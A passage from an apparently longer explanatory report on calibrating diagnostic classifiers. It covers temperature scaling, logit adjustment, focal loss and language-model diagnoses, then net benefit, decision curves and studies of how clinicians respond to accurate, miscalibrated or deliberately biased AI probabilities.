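A model's top probability can also mislead when it predicts rare classes. Suppose a skin program gives 1,000 lesions a top probability of 80%, calling 900 of them moles and 100 melanomas. If 765 of the moles and 35 of the melanomas are correct, the program is right 80% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when it predicts melanoma. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes a stricter test, top-label calibration, which checks each predicted class separately. This test would still detect no miscalibration in the clinic example, because that model only predicts "healthy".

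Class-wise calibration still allows errors that cancel across groups of patients, as in this example with 300 other patients.

| Patients | Predicted: healthy, mild, severe | Actual: healthy, mild, severe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 70%, 25%, 5% |
| 100 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 65%, 15%, 20% |
| 100 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 55%, 30%, 15% |

Of the 200 patients with a predicted 10% risk of the severe form, 20 (exactly 10%) have it, and every other number in the "predicted" column also matches the observed rate. But the severe form is three times as common in the third group as in the first, and a doctor could not tell this even from the complete list of probabilities.

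Checking the calibration of complete lists of probabilities is rarely practical. If a program rounded every probability to a multiple of 10%, three classes would allow 66 different lists, and seven would allow 8,008, more than the number of distinct lesions in HAM10000. With 30 classes there would be over 600 million. *Top-label calibration* calls the test infeasible with as few as four or five classes, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases it needs grows exponentially with the number of classes. Class-wise calibration is the realistic goal, but even that is hard for the rarest conditions. The 73 dermatofibromas are fewer than the 100 events that Collins and colleagues recommend as a minimum, even before the data are split into training and test sets.

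Whether a classifier is calibrated also depends on who decides the correct diagnosis. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) studies this by simulating nine dermatologists per image, whose agreement averages 75%. A classifier that gives the consensus diagnosis a probability of 95% could be calibrated against the consensus and still be overconfident about what another dermatologist would decide.

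### Why neural networks became overconfident

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that modern networks no longer did. It compared a 5-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 categories. The newer network was more accurate, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of its top predictions was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older one.

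Training can make a network overconfident because it minimises the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. Suppose a network scores the correct class 2 points above the only other class. Softmax turns this lead into a probability of 88%, with a penalty of 0.13. Doubling all the scores raises the lead to 4 and the probability to 98%, and lowers the penalty to 0.02. So a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still reduce the penalty by making its scores larger. On new examples some of its predictions are wrong, and the larger scores give those errors higher probabilities.

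Late in one training run, Guo and colleagues saw the logarithmic score on new images get worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have continued training. Calibration also got worse in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalisation (a technique that rescales the signals between layers) and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights similar to ridge regression. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved that these design choices caused the problem.

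Not all later networks follow this pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) finds consistent differences between families of networks, some of which are underconfident, meaning their predictions are too cautious. In medicine, *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* tests three networks on photographs of the retina, two pretrained on medical images and one of an older design. All three had an ECE between 0.015 and 0.024 before any correction, on data from the same source as their training data. *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models* reports mild underconfidence in two of its networks. Developers therefore have to measure whether a network is overconfident or underconfident instead of assuming it.

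*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines chest X-ray classifiers built on MedCLIP, a model that links medical images with text. All were miscalibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. The best calibrated classifier detected enlarged hearts, the task with the most positive cases, and the worst calibration was in the subgroup with the fewest. Part of this difference may be due to chance, since a calibration curve based on few positive cases is unreliable.

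### What a single temperature can correct

Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number T before softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The developer chooses the T that gives the best logarithmic score on cases the network did not train on. Changing T does not change the order of the classes for each patient, so accuracy stays the same.

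Two related methods fit more parameters than this one. Vector scaling multiplies each class's score by its own weight and adds its own constant, so it has 2K parameters for K classes. Matrix scaling lets every score affect every class, so it has K² + K parameters. The table shows the ECE of the top prediction in some of Guo and colleagues' experiments.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
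|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% | 2.09% | 13.24% |
| 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% |
| 50 layers, 200 bird species | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.00% | 21.13% |
| 161 layers, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 6.28% | 1.99% | 2.24% | no result |

Temperature scaling, which fits one parameter, worked at least as well as methods that fit 200 or more. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling had to estimate 10,100 parameters from 5,000 images and badly overfitted. Vector scaling gave every class nearly the same weight, so Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of neural networks is essentially one-dimensional.

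But they measured only the top prediction, and CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in every class. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that vector scaling does better than temperature scaling on measures that check each class, although temperature scaling does better for the top prediction.

The clinic's three-class model shows why. After temperature scaling, the log of the ratio between two probabilities is

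ln(p_j / p_k) = (z_j − z_k) / T

so every comparison between classes shrinks or grows by the same factor. Among the 200 patients at highest risk, correcting the severe form relative to "healthy" would require a T of 2.1, while correcting the mild form would require 0.72. The best compromise for all 10,000 patients is about 1.07. It raises the predicted risk of the severe form in the top group from 0.75% to 1.0%, when the actual risk is 7.5%. It also raises the lowest group's total risk of disease from 0.5%, which was correct, to 0.7%.

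Rare classes have little influence on the temperature T because most of the cases used to fit it belong to frequent classes. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tests several corrections on versions of CIFAR-100 with mild and extreme imbalance. Most did much worse when the imbalance was extreme.

*RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* shows the limit of temperature scaling in medical data. In the study, 26.1% of the development cases were malignant, compared with 47.8% of the test cases. A temperature of 1.243 improved the ECE on the development data, but the ECE on the test data was higher. The researchers then added a constant to every patient's log-odds, based on the two prevalences, which works out at 0.95. This cut the test ECE by 39%. The constant moved all the predictions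 towards malignancy, which temperature scaling cannot do.

The same study reports a much higher ECE for malignant cases than for benign ones, before and after scaling. With only two classes, ordinary class-wise ECE is the same for both, so the study presumably split the cases by true or predicted diagnosis. If it used the true diagnosis, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap, for the same reason that undermines Wallace and Dahabreh's argument about low probabilities among known cases.

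### Correcting each class separately

Vector scaling can fully correct the clinic's model, because the error for each class is the same in all three groups. The predicted ratio of severe to healthy is ten times too low, so the correction adds ln(10), or 2.30, to the severe form's score. It also subtracts 0.20 from the mild form's score. These constants are hard to estimate, because the precision of the severe form's constant depends on the number of severe cases, and the whole clinic has only 40.

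Zadrozny and Elkan introduced another approach, which treats a choice among K classes as K yes-or-no problems. The developer recalibrates each class against all the others, for instance with isotonic regression, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. This division can disturb the calibration again. If the separate corrections gave a patient 60%, 40% and 20%, dividing by 1.2 would turn the 20% into 17%.

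A compromise is to use one temperature per class. Frenkel and Goldberger's version, described in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023), picks the temperatures that give the lowest ECE on validation data. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) calibrated each class separately in a program that sorts skin lesions into four classes. The program was still less well calibrated on smartphone photographs from another source than on images like its training data, and its F1, averaged over the classes, fell from 74.3% to 54.9%.

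### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment has a different aim, which is to choose rare classes more often. Menon and colleagues published it in 2021. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives the rule, which picks the class with the highest value of

z_k − τ × ln(π_k)

where π_k is the share of class k in the training data and τ sets the strength of the adjustment. In the snake data, the most common species had 6,472 images and the rarest had 5. With τ = 1, the rule multiplies the rarest species' probability by about 1,300 relative to the most common one's.

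With τ = 1, the rule amounts to dividing each probability by the class's share, as in Collell and colleagues' threshold-moving. It minimises the balanced error, the average of the error rates in each class, so a mistake on one of the clinic's 40 severe cases counts as much as 245 mistakes on healthy patients. Applying softmax to the adjusted scores gives the probabilities for a population in which every class is equally common. The table applies the rule to the correct three-class probabilities.

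| Patients | Correct: healthy, mild, severe | After logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 99.5%, 0.4%, 0.1% | 67.0%, 16.5%, 16.5% |
| 800 | 90%, 8%, 2% | 8.4%, 45.8%, 45.8% |
| 200 | 62.5%, 30%, 7.5% | 1.7%, 49.2%, 49.2% |

The two forms have equal values because the features in this example do not distinguish them. A doctor who read the last row as a forecast would expect 98 severe cases among the 200 patients, when there are actually 15. The adjusted numbers are useful for choosing a label but should not be given to patients.

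The method also has a training version, in which the developer adds τ × ln(π_k) to the scores inside the training penalty. With τ = 1, the network's own scores are then balanced. Adding ln(π_k) back before softmax gives probabilities for the original population, so the developer can still obtain calibrated risks. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes a generalisation by Hong and colleagues that replaces π_k with the class shares of any target population.

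*Balanced Product* also stresses that logit adjustment works properly only if the original probabilities are calibrated. The clinic's faulty model gives the severe form a tenth of its correct probability. After the adjustment, it labels the 1,000 patients in the upper two groups as mild and still finds none of the 40 severe cases.

Logit adjustment is usually tested on data with equal classes, which is the population it targets. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) reports results for networks trained on ten classes with an imbalance of 30 to 1. Logit adjustment had higher balanced accuracy than ordinary training, which scored about 0.16, compared with 0.10 for guessing. Several methods also had a small ECE because their predictions contained almost no information, and their other scores were close to those of a model that gives every class a probability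 of 10%.

### Focal loss

Focal loss changes the training penalty from −ln(p) to

−(1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

where p is the probability of the correct class and γ is usually about 2. A case that the model already gets right with 90% confidence then has a weight of 0.01, and a case with 10% has a weight of 0.81. Developers use it to focus training on difficult cases. *SkinCLIP-VL* (2026), for example, applies it to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images in eight very unequal classes. But as *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning* (2026) points out, the weight ignores how common a class is. Rare cases gain weight only because models tend to predict them badly.

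Focal loss also distorts probabilities, because the prediction that minimises it is not the true risk. For the original two-class clinic with γ = 2, the best predictions are 12% for the patients whose risk is 0.5%, 31% for those at 10% and 45% for those at 37.5%. These predictions add up to about 1,440 expected cases instead of 200. Focal loss moves every prediction towards 50%, which can help an overconfident network but harms a calibrated one. The ranking does not change, so recalibration on data with the natural class proportions can correct the probabilities.

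### Diagnoses from language models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can suggest any disease they can name, so they have no fixed list of diagnoses and no softmax over diagnoses. Developers mainly get a probability for a diagnosis by asking the model for a percentage, reading off the probability it gives to the words of the diagnosis, or asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives that diagnosis.

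All three ways of getting a probability from a language model have weaknesses. A percentage in the model's answer is generated text, and nothing in the method ties it to how often such patients have the disease. The probability of words depends on phrasing, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability of one disease. In the title of a study cited by *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), Gao and colleagues write that next-word probability "is not pre-test probability". Asking the question repeatedly works poorly for rare diseases. If a model names a disease in 1% of its answers, 20 repetitions will miss it 82% of the time.

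Several studies find that language models do worse on rare diseases. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, then a leading model, included the right rare disease among its five suggestions in 56.8% of simulated conversations with patients. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tests open models on hospital notes and attributes most failures to ranking errors, in which the models placed other conditions above the correct rare one even when the notes contained the relevant symptoms.

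*MoBayes* (2026) sorts 49 diseases into common, medium and rare, and finds that a language model working alone performs much worse on the rarer ones. It attributes this to the model giving too much probability to diseases that appear more often in medical text. It proposes letting the language model handle the conversation while a separate program applies Bayes' rule to tables of symptoms for each disease. The accuracy of this combination hardly changed with prevalence.

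Lower accuracy on rare diseases does not by itself prove that a classifier is biased. The clinic's correct model finds no rare cases at a 50% cut-off, and a good doctor also considers common diseases first. A classifier would be biased if it favoured diseases according to their share of medical writing rather than their share of patients. To tell which of the two it follows, researchers need a measure of rarity that does not come from text. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) uses the prevalence classes of Orphanet, a rare-disease database. The two rarest classes cover conditions with fewer than 10 cases per million people.

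*MoBayes* contains indirect evidence about calibration. The language model declined to give a diagnosis more often in rare cases, so it had some signal that they were difficult. But even on the rare cases it did answer, it was less accurate than the Bayesian program. For language models in general, *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, a paper from the same year.

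These doubts concern probabilities, and the best systems are now very accurate. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of experts that asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (Mercer, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians 47%.

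The benchmark recorded accuracy, the evidence requested and the cost of tests, but none of these shows whether a stated probability is right. A system that is correct in 83% of cases is calibrated on average only if its average confidence is also 83%. If it reported 95% every time, its confidence would be 12 points too high, even if it were far more accurate than the physicians.

Journals also publish cases because they are unusual, so rare diseases are far more common among them than among patients at a clinic. If a disease accounts for 1 of the 304 journal cases but affects 1 in 100,000 patients at a clinic, evidence that would justify a probability of 50% among the journal cases would justify only 0.3% at the clinic. The calculation is the same one that corrects a rebalanced model. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare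 its assessments with those of physicians.

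## How wrong risk estimates change treatment decisions and clinicians' judgement

A wrong probability does harm only when someone acts on it, and the amount of harm depends on the decision and on how much the doctor trusts the estimate. Statisticians can calculate this harm for any fixed decision rule, using a measure called net benefit. Learning how doctors respond to a displayed probability requires experiments, which are fewer and harder to interpret than these calculations.

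### Net benefit

Net benefit counts the ill patients a model finds and subtracts the false alarms, after scaling them down because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed case. The scale comes from the cut-off. Vickers and Elkin, who introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), start from the risk at which a patient would choose treatment, because it reveals how the patient weighs the two kinds of error. This is Elkan's cost-based cut-off read in the other direction. If a patient would accept a scan at a 5% risk of disease and refuse it at anything lower, each false alarm counts as 1/19 of a case found. For any cut-off t and n patients,

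net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Flagging no one has a net benefit of 0. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* points out that the highest possible net benefit is the event rate, because a perfect model finds every case and raises no false alarms. In the clinic, the event rate is 2%, so the maximum is 0.02.

The clinic's calibrated model and the model trained on balanced data have the same AUC, 0.86, but different net benefits at a 5% cut-off. Of 10,000 patients, the calibrated model flags 1,000, of whom 155 have the disease and 845 do not. Net benefit at this cut-off counts each false alarm as 1/19 of a detected case, so the 845 false alarms cancel out 44.5 cases. That leaves 110.5 cases per 10,000 patients, a net benefit of 0.011. The model trained on balanced data predicts a risk of at least 19.8% for every patient, so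 it flags all 10,000. It finds all 200 cases, but its 9,800 false alarms cancel out 516, giving a net benefit of −0.032. This is worse than scanning nobody, which has a net benefit of 0.

### The decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the cut-off for the model, for flagging everyone and for flagging no one. The table shows four points on the clinic's curves. The last three columns give net benefit per 10,000 patients, which is the number of cases found minus the weighted number of false alarms.

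| Cut-off | False alarms that cancel one case | Calibrated model | Rebalanced model | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 146 | 101 | 101 |
| 5% | 19 | 111 | −316 | −316 |
| 20% | 4 | 44 | −56 | −2,250 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 21 | −207 | −4,000 |

Flagging everyone becomes harmful once the cut-off passes the prevalence of 2%. The rebalanced model flags everyone at cut-offs up to 19.8%, so it also becomes harmful above 2%. At 20% it stops flagging the 9,000 patients at lowest risk and performs slightly better, but it still flags 800 people whose real risk is only 10%. The harm is large across the low cut-offs that doctors would choose for a rare and serious disease.

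Decision curves also help when one model ranks patients better and another has better probabilities. A later paper on the method's confidence intervals, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, gives the example of Nam and colleagues, who compared two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The Sunnybrook model had an AUC of 0.67, against 0.61 for the other model, but it was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't choose between the models from either fact alone. Net benefit puts both on one scale, at the cut-offs where men and their doctors would choose a biopsy.

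Van den Goorbergh and colleagues drew decision curves for their models of ovarian cancer. The models trained on rebalanced data were much less useful than those trained on the original data, and their net benefit was negative at cut-offs of 30% or more. Rebalancing had multiplied the predicted odds of malignancy by about 4.2, so a doctor who meant to refer women at a 30% risk would have started referring them at a real risk of about 9%.

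*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* writes net benefit in a form that lets readers check such results from published figures:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t / (1 − t)

In the ovarian test data, 20.8% of the tumours were malignant. At a 50% cut-off, where one false alarm cancels out one detected malignancy, the model trained on the original data (sensitivity 31%, specificity 96%) has a net benefit of 0.033. The rebalanced models (sensitivity around 72%, specificity around 76%) have a net benefit of about −0.040. Per 1,000 women, they would find about 150 of the 208 malignancies but also flag about 190 women with benign tumours. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues warn that doctors using such a model may refer women to specialised cancer surgery too quickly.

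### Risks that are too low

Underestimating risk gives false reassurance. Suppose a fault cuts every clinic patient's predicted odds to a third of the correct value. The predicted risks for the three groups would then be 0.17%, 3.6% and 16.7%. At a 5% cut-off, the software would flag only the top 200 patients and miss the 80 ill people in the middle group. Net benefit would fall from 0.011 to 0.007.

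This looks mild next to the rebalanced model's −0.032 because net benefit cannot fall below zero when every prediction is too low. Everyone the software flags then has a real risk above the cut-off, so each flag is worthwhile on average. But zero is the net benefit of treating no one, which is the right comparison only if doctors would otherwise do nothing.

Suppose instead that the clinic gives all 10,000 patients a cheap blood test, and that its doctors consider the test worthwhile at any risk above 0.4%. With the correct model, they would keep testing everyone, because even the lowest-risk group has a risk of 0.5%. The faulty software gives that group a risk of 0.17%, so the doctors would stop testing its 9,000 patients, 45 of whom are ill. Net benefit would fall from 0.0161 to 0.0152, which is still better than testing no one but worse than the clinic's previous practice of testing everyone.

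Whether a low predicted probability is reassuring also depends on the outcome being predicted. Andersen and colleagues warn that risk estimates that are too high or too low can cause needless alarm and unwarranted treatment, or give false hope of a good result. For a patient with the average survival chance in their sepsis data, rebalancing would have lowered the predicted chance from 92.6% to about 50%.

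### Can a new cut-off rescue the model?

The rebalanced model fails only because the doctors apply a 5% cut-off to numbers on a different scale. A 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying these by 49 gives a probability of 72%. A 72% cut-off on the rebalanced model flags the same 1,000 patients as a 5% cut-off on the correct model, so the net benefit is again 0.011. If the software only sends one kind of alert under one fixed rule, a developer can choose the cut-off on the model's own scale and ignore calibration.

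But many medical cut-offs come from outside the model. If a guideline recommends a scan at a 5% risk, a doctor who follows it will compare the model's prediction with 5%. Cut-offs also differ between patients. One patient may want the scan at a 2% risk because a parent died of the disease, and another may refuse it below 15%. On the rebalanced scale, these cut-offs become 50% and 90%. A table that converts every possible cut-off would amount to recalibrating the model, because a doctor could use it to convert the predictions instead.

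Van den Goorbergh and colleagues add that the right cut-off depends on the health system, the patient's values and other information about the patient. A doctor has to combine new information with the model's estimate. Suppose a patient from the 10% group has a negative follow-up test with a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The risk falls to 2.2%, but a doctor who starts from the rebalanced model's 84.5% would arrive at 52% and probably continue to treat the patient as ill.

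An adjusted cut-off can also hide the risk. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) analyses the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The software was highly sensitive to skin cancer, but its diagnosis matched the laboratory's in only 28.6% of cases. One possible reason is that the software may label a lesion a melanoma when it estimates only a 5% chance of melanoma, a setting that each hospital trust can adjust. A low cut-off is a sensible way to avoid missing cancers, but a dermatologist who sees only the word "melanoma" can't tell a 5% risk from a 95% one.

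### How doctors estimate risk on their own

Net benefit assumes that doctors always follow the cut-off. In practice, doctors also estimate the patient's risk themselves, and in principle they could notice when a model's prediction is absurd. Their chance of noticing depends on how accurate their own estimates are.

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in US primary care. Just over half were residents (doctors in training). They read short descriptions of patients and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research. The table gives the median estimates, with the panel's ranges in brackets.

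| Suspected condition | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Every estimate is too high, mostly because the practitioners overestimated the probability of disease before the test. Some also misjudged the tests. Their estimates implied that a positive exercise test multiplies the odds of heart disease by 21, when the evidence supports a factor of 2.0 to 2.7. For breast cancer, the typical practitioner gave the same 5% before a mammogram and after a negative one, although a negative result should lower the probability.

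In another survey question, which supplied all the numbers, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of disease after a positive result was 95%. The correct answer is 2%, because about 50 healthy people test positive for each ill one.

These errors probably affect treatment. For the pneumonia patient, 99.6% of the practitioners would prescribe antibiotics after a positive chest X-ray, and 72.5% would do so even after a negative one. These answers come from written cases, and practitioners may act differently with real patients. One participant's remarks suggested to Morgan and colleagues that practitioners often do not think in probabilities. AHRQ, a US government health agency, reports that medical training rarely teaches probabilistic reasoning as part of clinical work.

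The practitioners' mistake resembles the effect of rebalancing on a model. Estimating the risk of breast cancer at 5% instead of 0.25% multiplies the odds by about 21, and training on balanced data multiplies the odds in the clinic by 49. A doctor who already puts the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 50% may not question a model that shows 84.5% for patients with a 10% risk, and might distrust a calibrated model because its numbers look too low. Morgan and colleagues did not test either reaction.

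### Clinicians with right and wrong software

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested how a classifier's probabilities affect clinicians' diagnoses. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Each participant diagnosed photographs of skin lesions, choosing among seven conditions, and then diagnosed them again with help from a neural network. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the network displayed a probability for each condition. Displaying only the probability that the lesion was malignant did not improve accuracy on this task.

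In a follow-up with 155 participants, the researchers secretly altered some of the displays. Where the network favoured the correct diagnosis, they moved its highest probability to a random wrong one. Compared with what participants achieved alone, accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 percentage points with genuine predictions and fell by 6.3 points with altered ones. Experienced clinicians were also misled.

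Newer software brings similar gains. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed the same seven conditions with and without the probabilities from a model called PanDerm. With the probabilities, their accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. The least skilled clinicians gained 17 percentage points and the most skilled gained 6. PanDerm alone scored 81%, so clinicians using it were on average no more accurate than the model by itself.

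In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy more than a standard model raised it. The study randomised 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Their accuracy was 73.0% without a model. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

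According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray the model relied on. For the biased model, the map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have revealed the fault. The clinicians who saw it still scored 9.1 points below their starting accuracy, and the 2.3-point difference between them and those who saw no map could easily be due to chance.

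These experiments show that clinicians often fail to catch a faulty model, but they can't show how much harm a pure calibration error does. Tschandl and colleagues moved the highest probability to the wrong diagnosis, and the biased pneumonia model detected age instead of disease. Such models rank patients badly, whereas a miscalibrated model with a good AUC ranks them well and only gets their probabilities wrong.

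Clinicians can also rely too little on the software. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists who were wrong switched to the software's correct answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the software was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. Their accuracy hardly improved. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), by contrast, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They also felt somewhat more confident when using the software, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence did not depend on whether the software was right.

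### Does the size of the number matter?

Calibration matters to clinicians because, as Tschandl and colleagues found, the size of a predicted probability affects their decisions, as well as which diagnosis comes first. When the network disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant was more likely to switch if the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than the participant's choice. Conditions with low probabilities barely affected decisions. An exaggerated probability would therefore probably change more minds than an accurate one, although the experiment did not compare the two directly.

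The network in that experiment probably overestimated the probability of rare conditions. The researchers weighted the classes in training according to their frequency. If they gave rare classes more weight, as is usual, the probabilities would suit a population in which all seven conditions are equally common. The first experiment used such a population, with four images of each condition in every batch of 28. In ordinary practice, where most pigmented lesions are moles, the displayed probabilities would be too high for rare conditions, and the gain in accuracy might be smaller.

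*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) varied the confidence that a breast cancer system displayed. Low confidence made participants trust the system less, agree with it less often and take longer to make diagnoses. High confidence did not significantly raise agreement, but it came with a small drop in performance, which may mean participants relied too much on software that was right only about 80% of the time.

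Doctors seem less likely to object to a prediction when its displayed confidence is high. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (2025), clinicians overrode only 1.7% of predictions displayed with 90–99% confidence. The paper presents this as support for accurately calibrated scores, but the override rate measures only acceptance, and clinicians might accept inflated scores as readily. In the clinic, the rebalanced model shows 96.7% for the top 200 patients, of whom 125 are healthy. If doctors overrode 1.7% of those predictions, they would correct at most about 3 errors.

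In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), 17 of the 22 health workers interviewed worried about software that gives wrong answers with high confidence. One surgeon said that junior doctors' mistakes are usually easy to detect, partly because the doctors sound unsure, but that a junior doctor may not dare to question a machine's confident answer.

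Software can also change how sure doctors are of their own judgement. When radiology residents reread mammograms with AI support in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, and their classification changed in 9.7%. The study had no group that reread the images without AI, so a second look alone may explain part of the change.

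*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Eleven radiologists and an AI model each assessed tumours on brain scans with and without the other's support. With support, the average difference in accuracy between confident and unconfident answers rose from 0.155 to 0.333. The researchers call this better calibration, but the difference is closer to a measure of discrimination, because it shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A radiologist who was 99% sure of answers that were right 80% of the time, and 90% sure of answers that were right 40% of the time, would score well on this measure and still be badly overconfident.

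### Experiments that change only the calibration

To isolate the effect of calibration, researchers have to keep the predictions the same and change only the stated confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, where 126 people had to say which of three places a city photograph came from. Each participant answered, saw the AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, but its average stated confidence differed between them.

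| AI's average stated confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct on average) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in either direction reduced the benefit participants got from the AI by around 40%. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice more often than those with the calibrated AI (41% against 28%), and those with the underconfident AI rejected correct advice more often (83% against 73%). Only about a quarter of the people in the two miscalibrated groups noticed anything wrong with the percentages.

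In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback after each practice task. This time, about three-quarters recognised the miscalibration. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its good advice. Their final accuracy did not significantly improve. This suggests that warning users about miscalibrated probabilities is a poor substitute for correcting them.

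The experiment tested only mean calibration, with small errors, on a low-pressure task. In the clinic, rebalancing turns a 10% risk into 84.5%. These results don't show whether such a large error would mislead doctors more or make them suspicious. Doctors may also behave differently from the general public. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* finds that its dermatologists followed correct advice less often, and kept to their own correct answers more often, than lay people who classified paintings in an earlier study.

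Two newer general studies suggest that displayed confidence is only one of several influences on whether people accept an AI's answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with AI systems, and the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. The quality of its explanations changed how much its confidence mattered. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answer. Explanations made them more confident but not more accurate. For each extra point of confidence in their own answer, their odds of accepting a conflicting recommendation fell by 42%.

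Tschandl and colleagues saw the same tendency among specialists. Experts who disagreed with the network changed their diagnosis 29.8% of the time when they were confident and 53.9% when they were not. If this holds for risk models, a miscalibrated probability will do the most damage when doctors are unsure, and hospitals buy the software for those cases.

### Effects on patients

No published trial seems to have compared patient outcomes between calibrated and miscalibrated versions of the same model. The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026) rates the certainty of the evidence on AI support as low for better diagnosis and very low for effects on referrals and testing. Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and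 3 of those 11 also found signs of excessive reliance or related biases.

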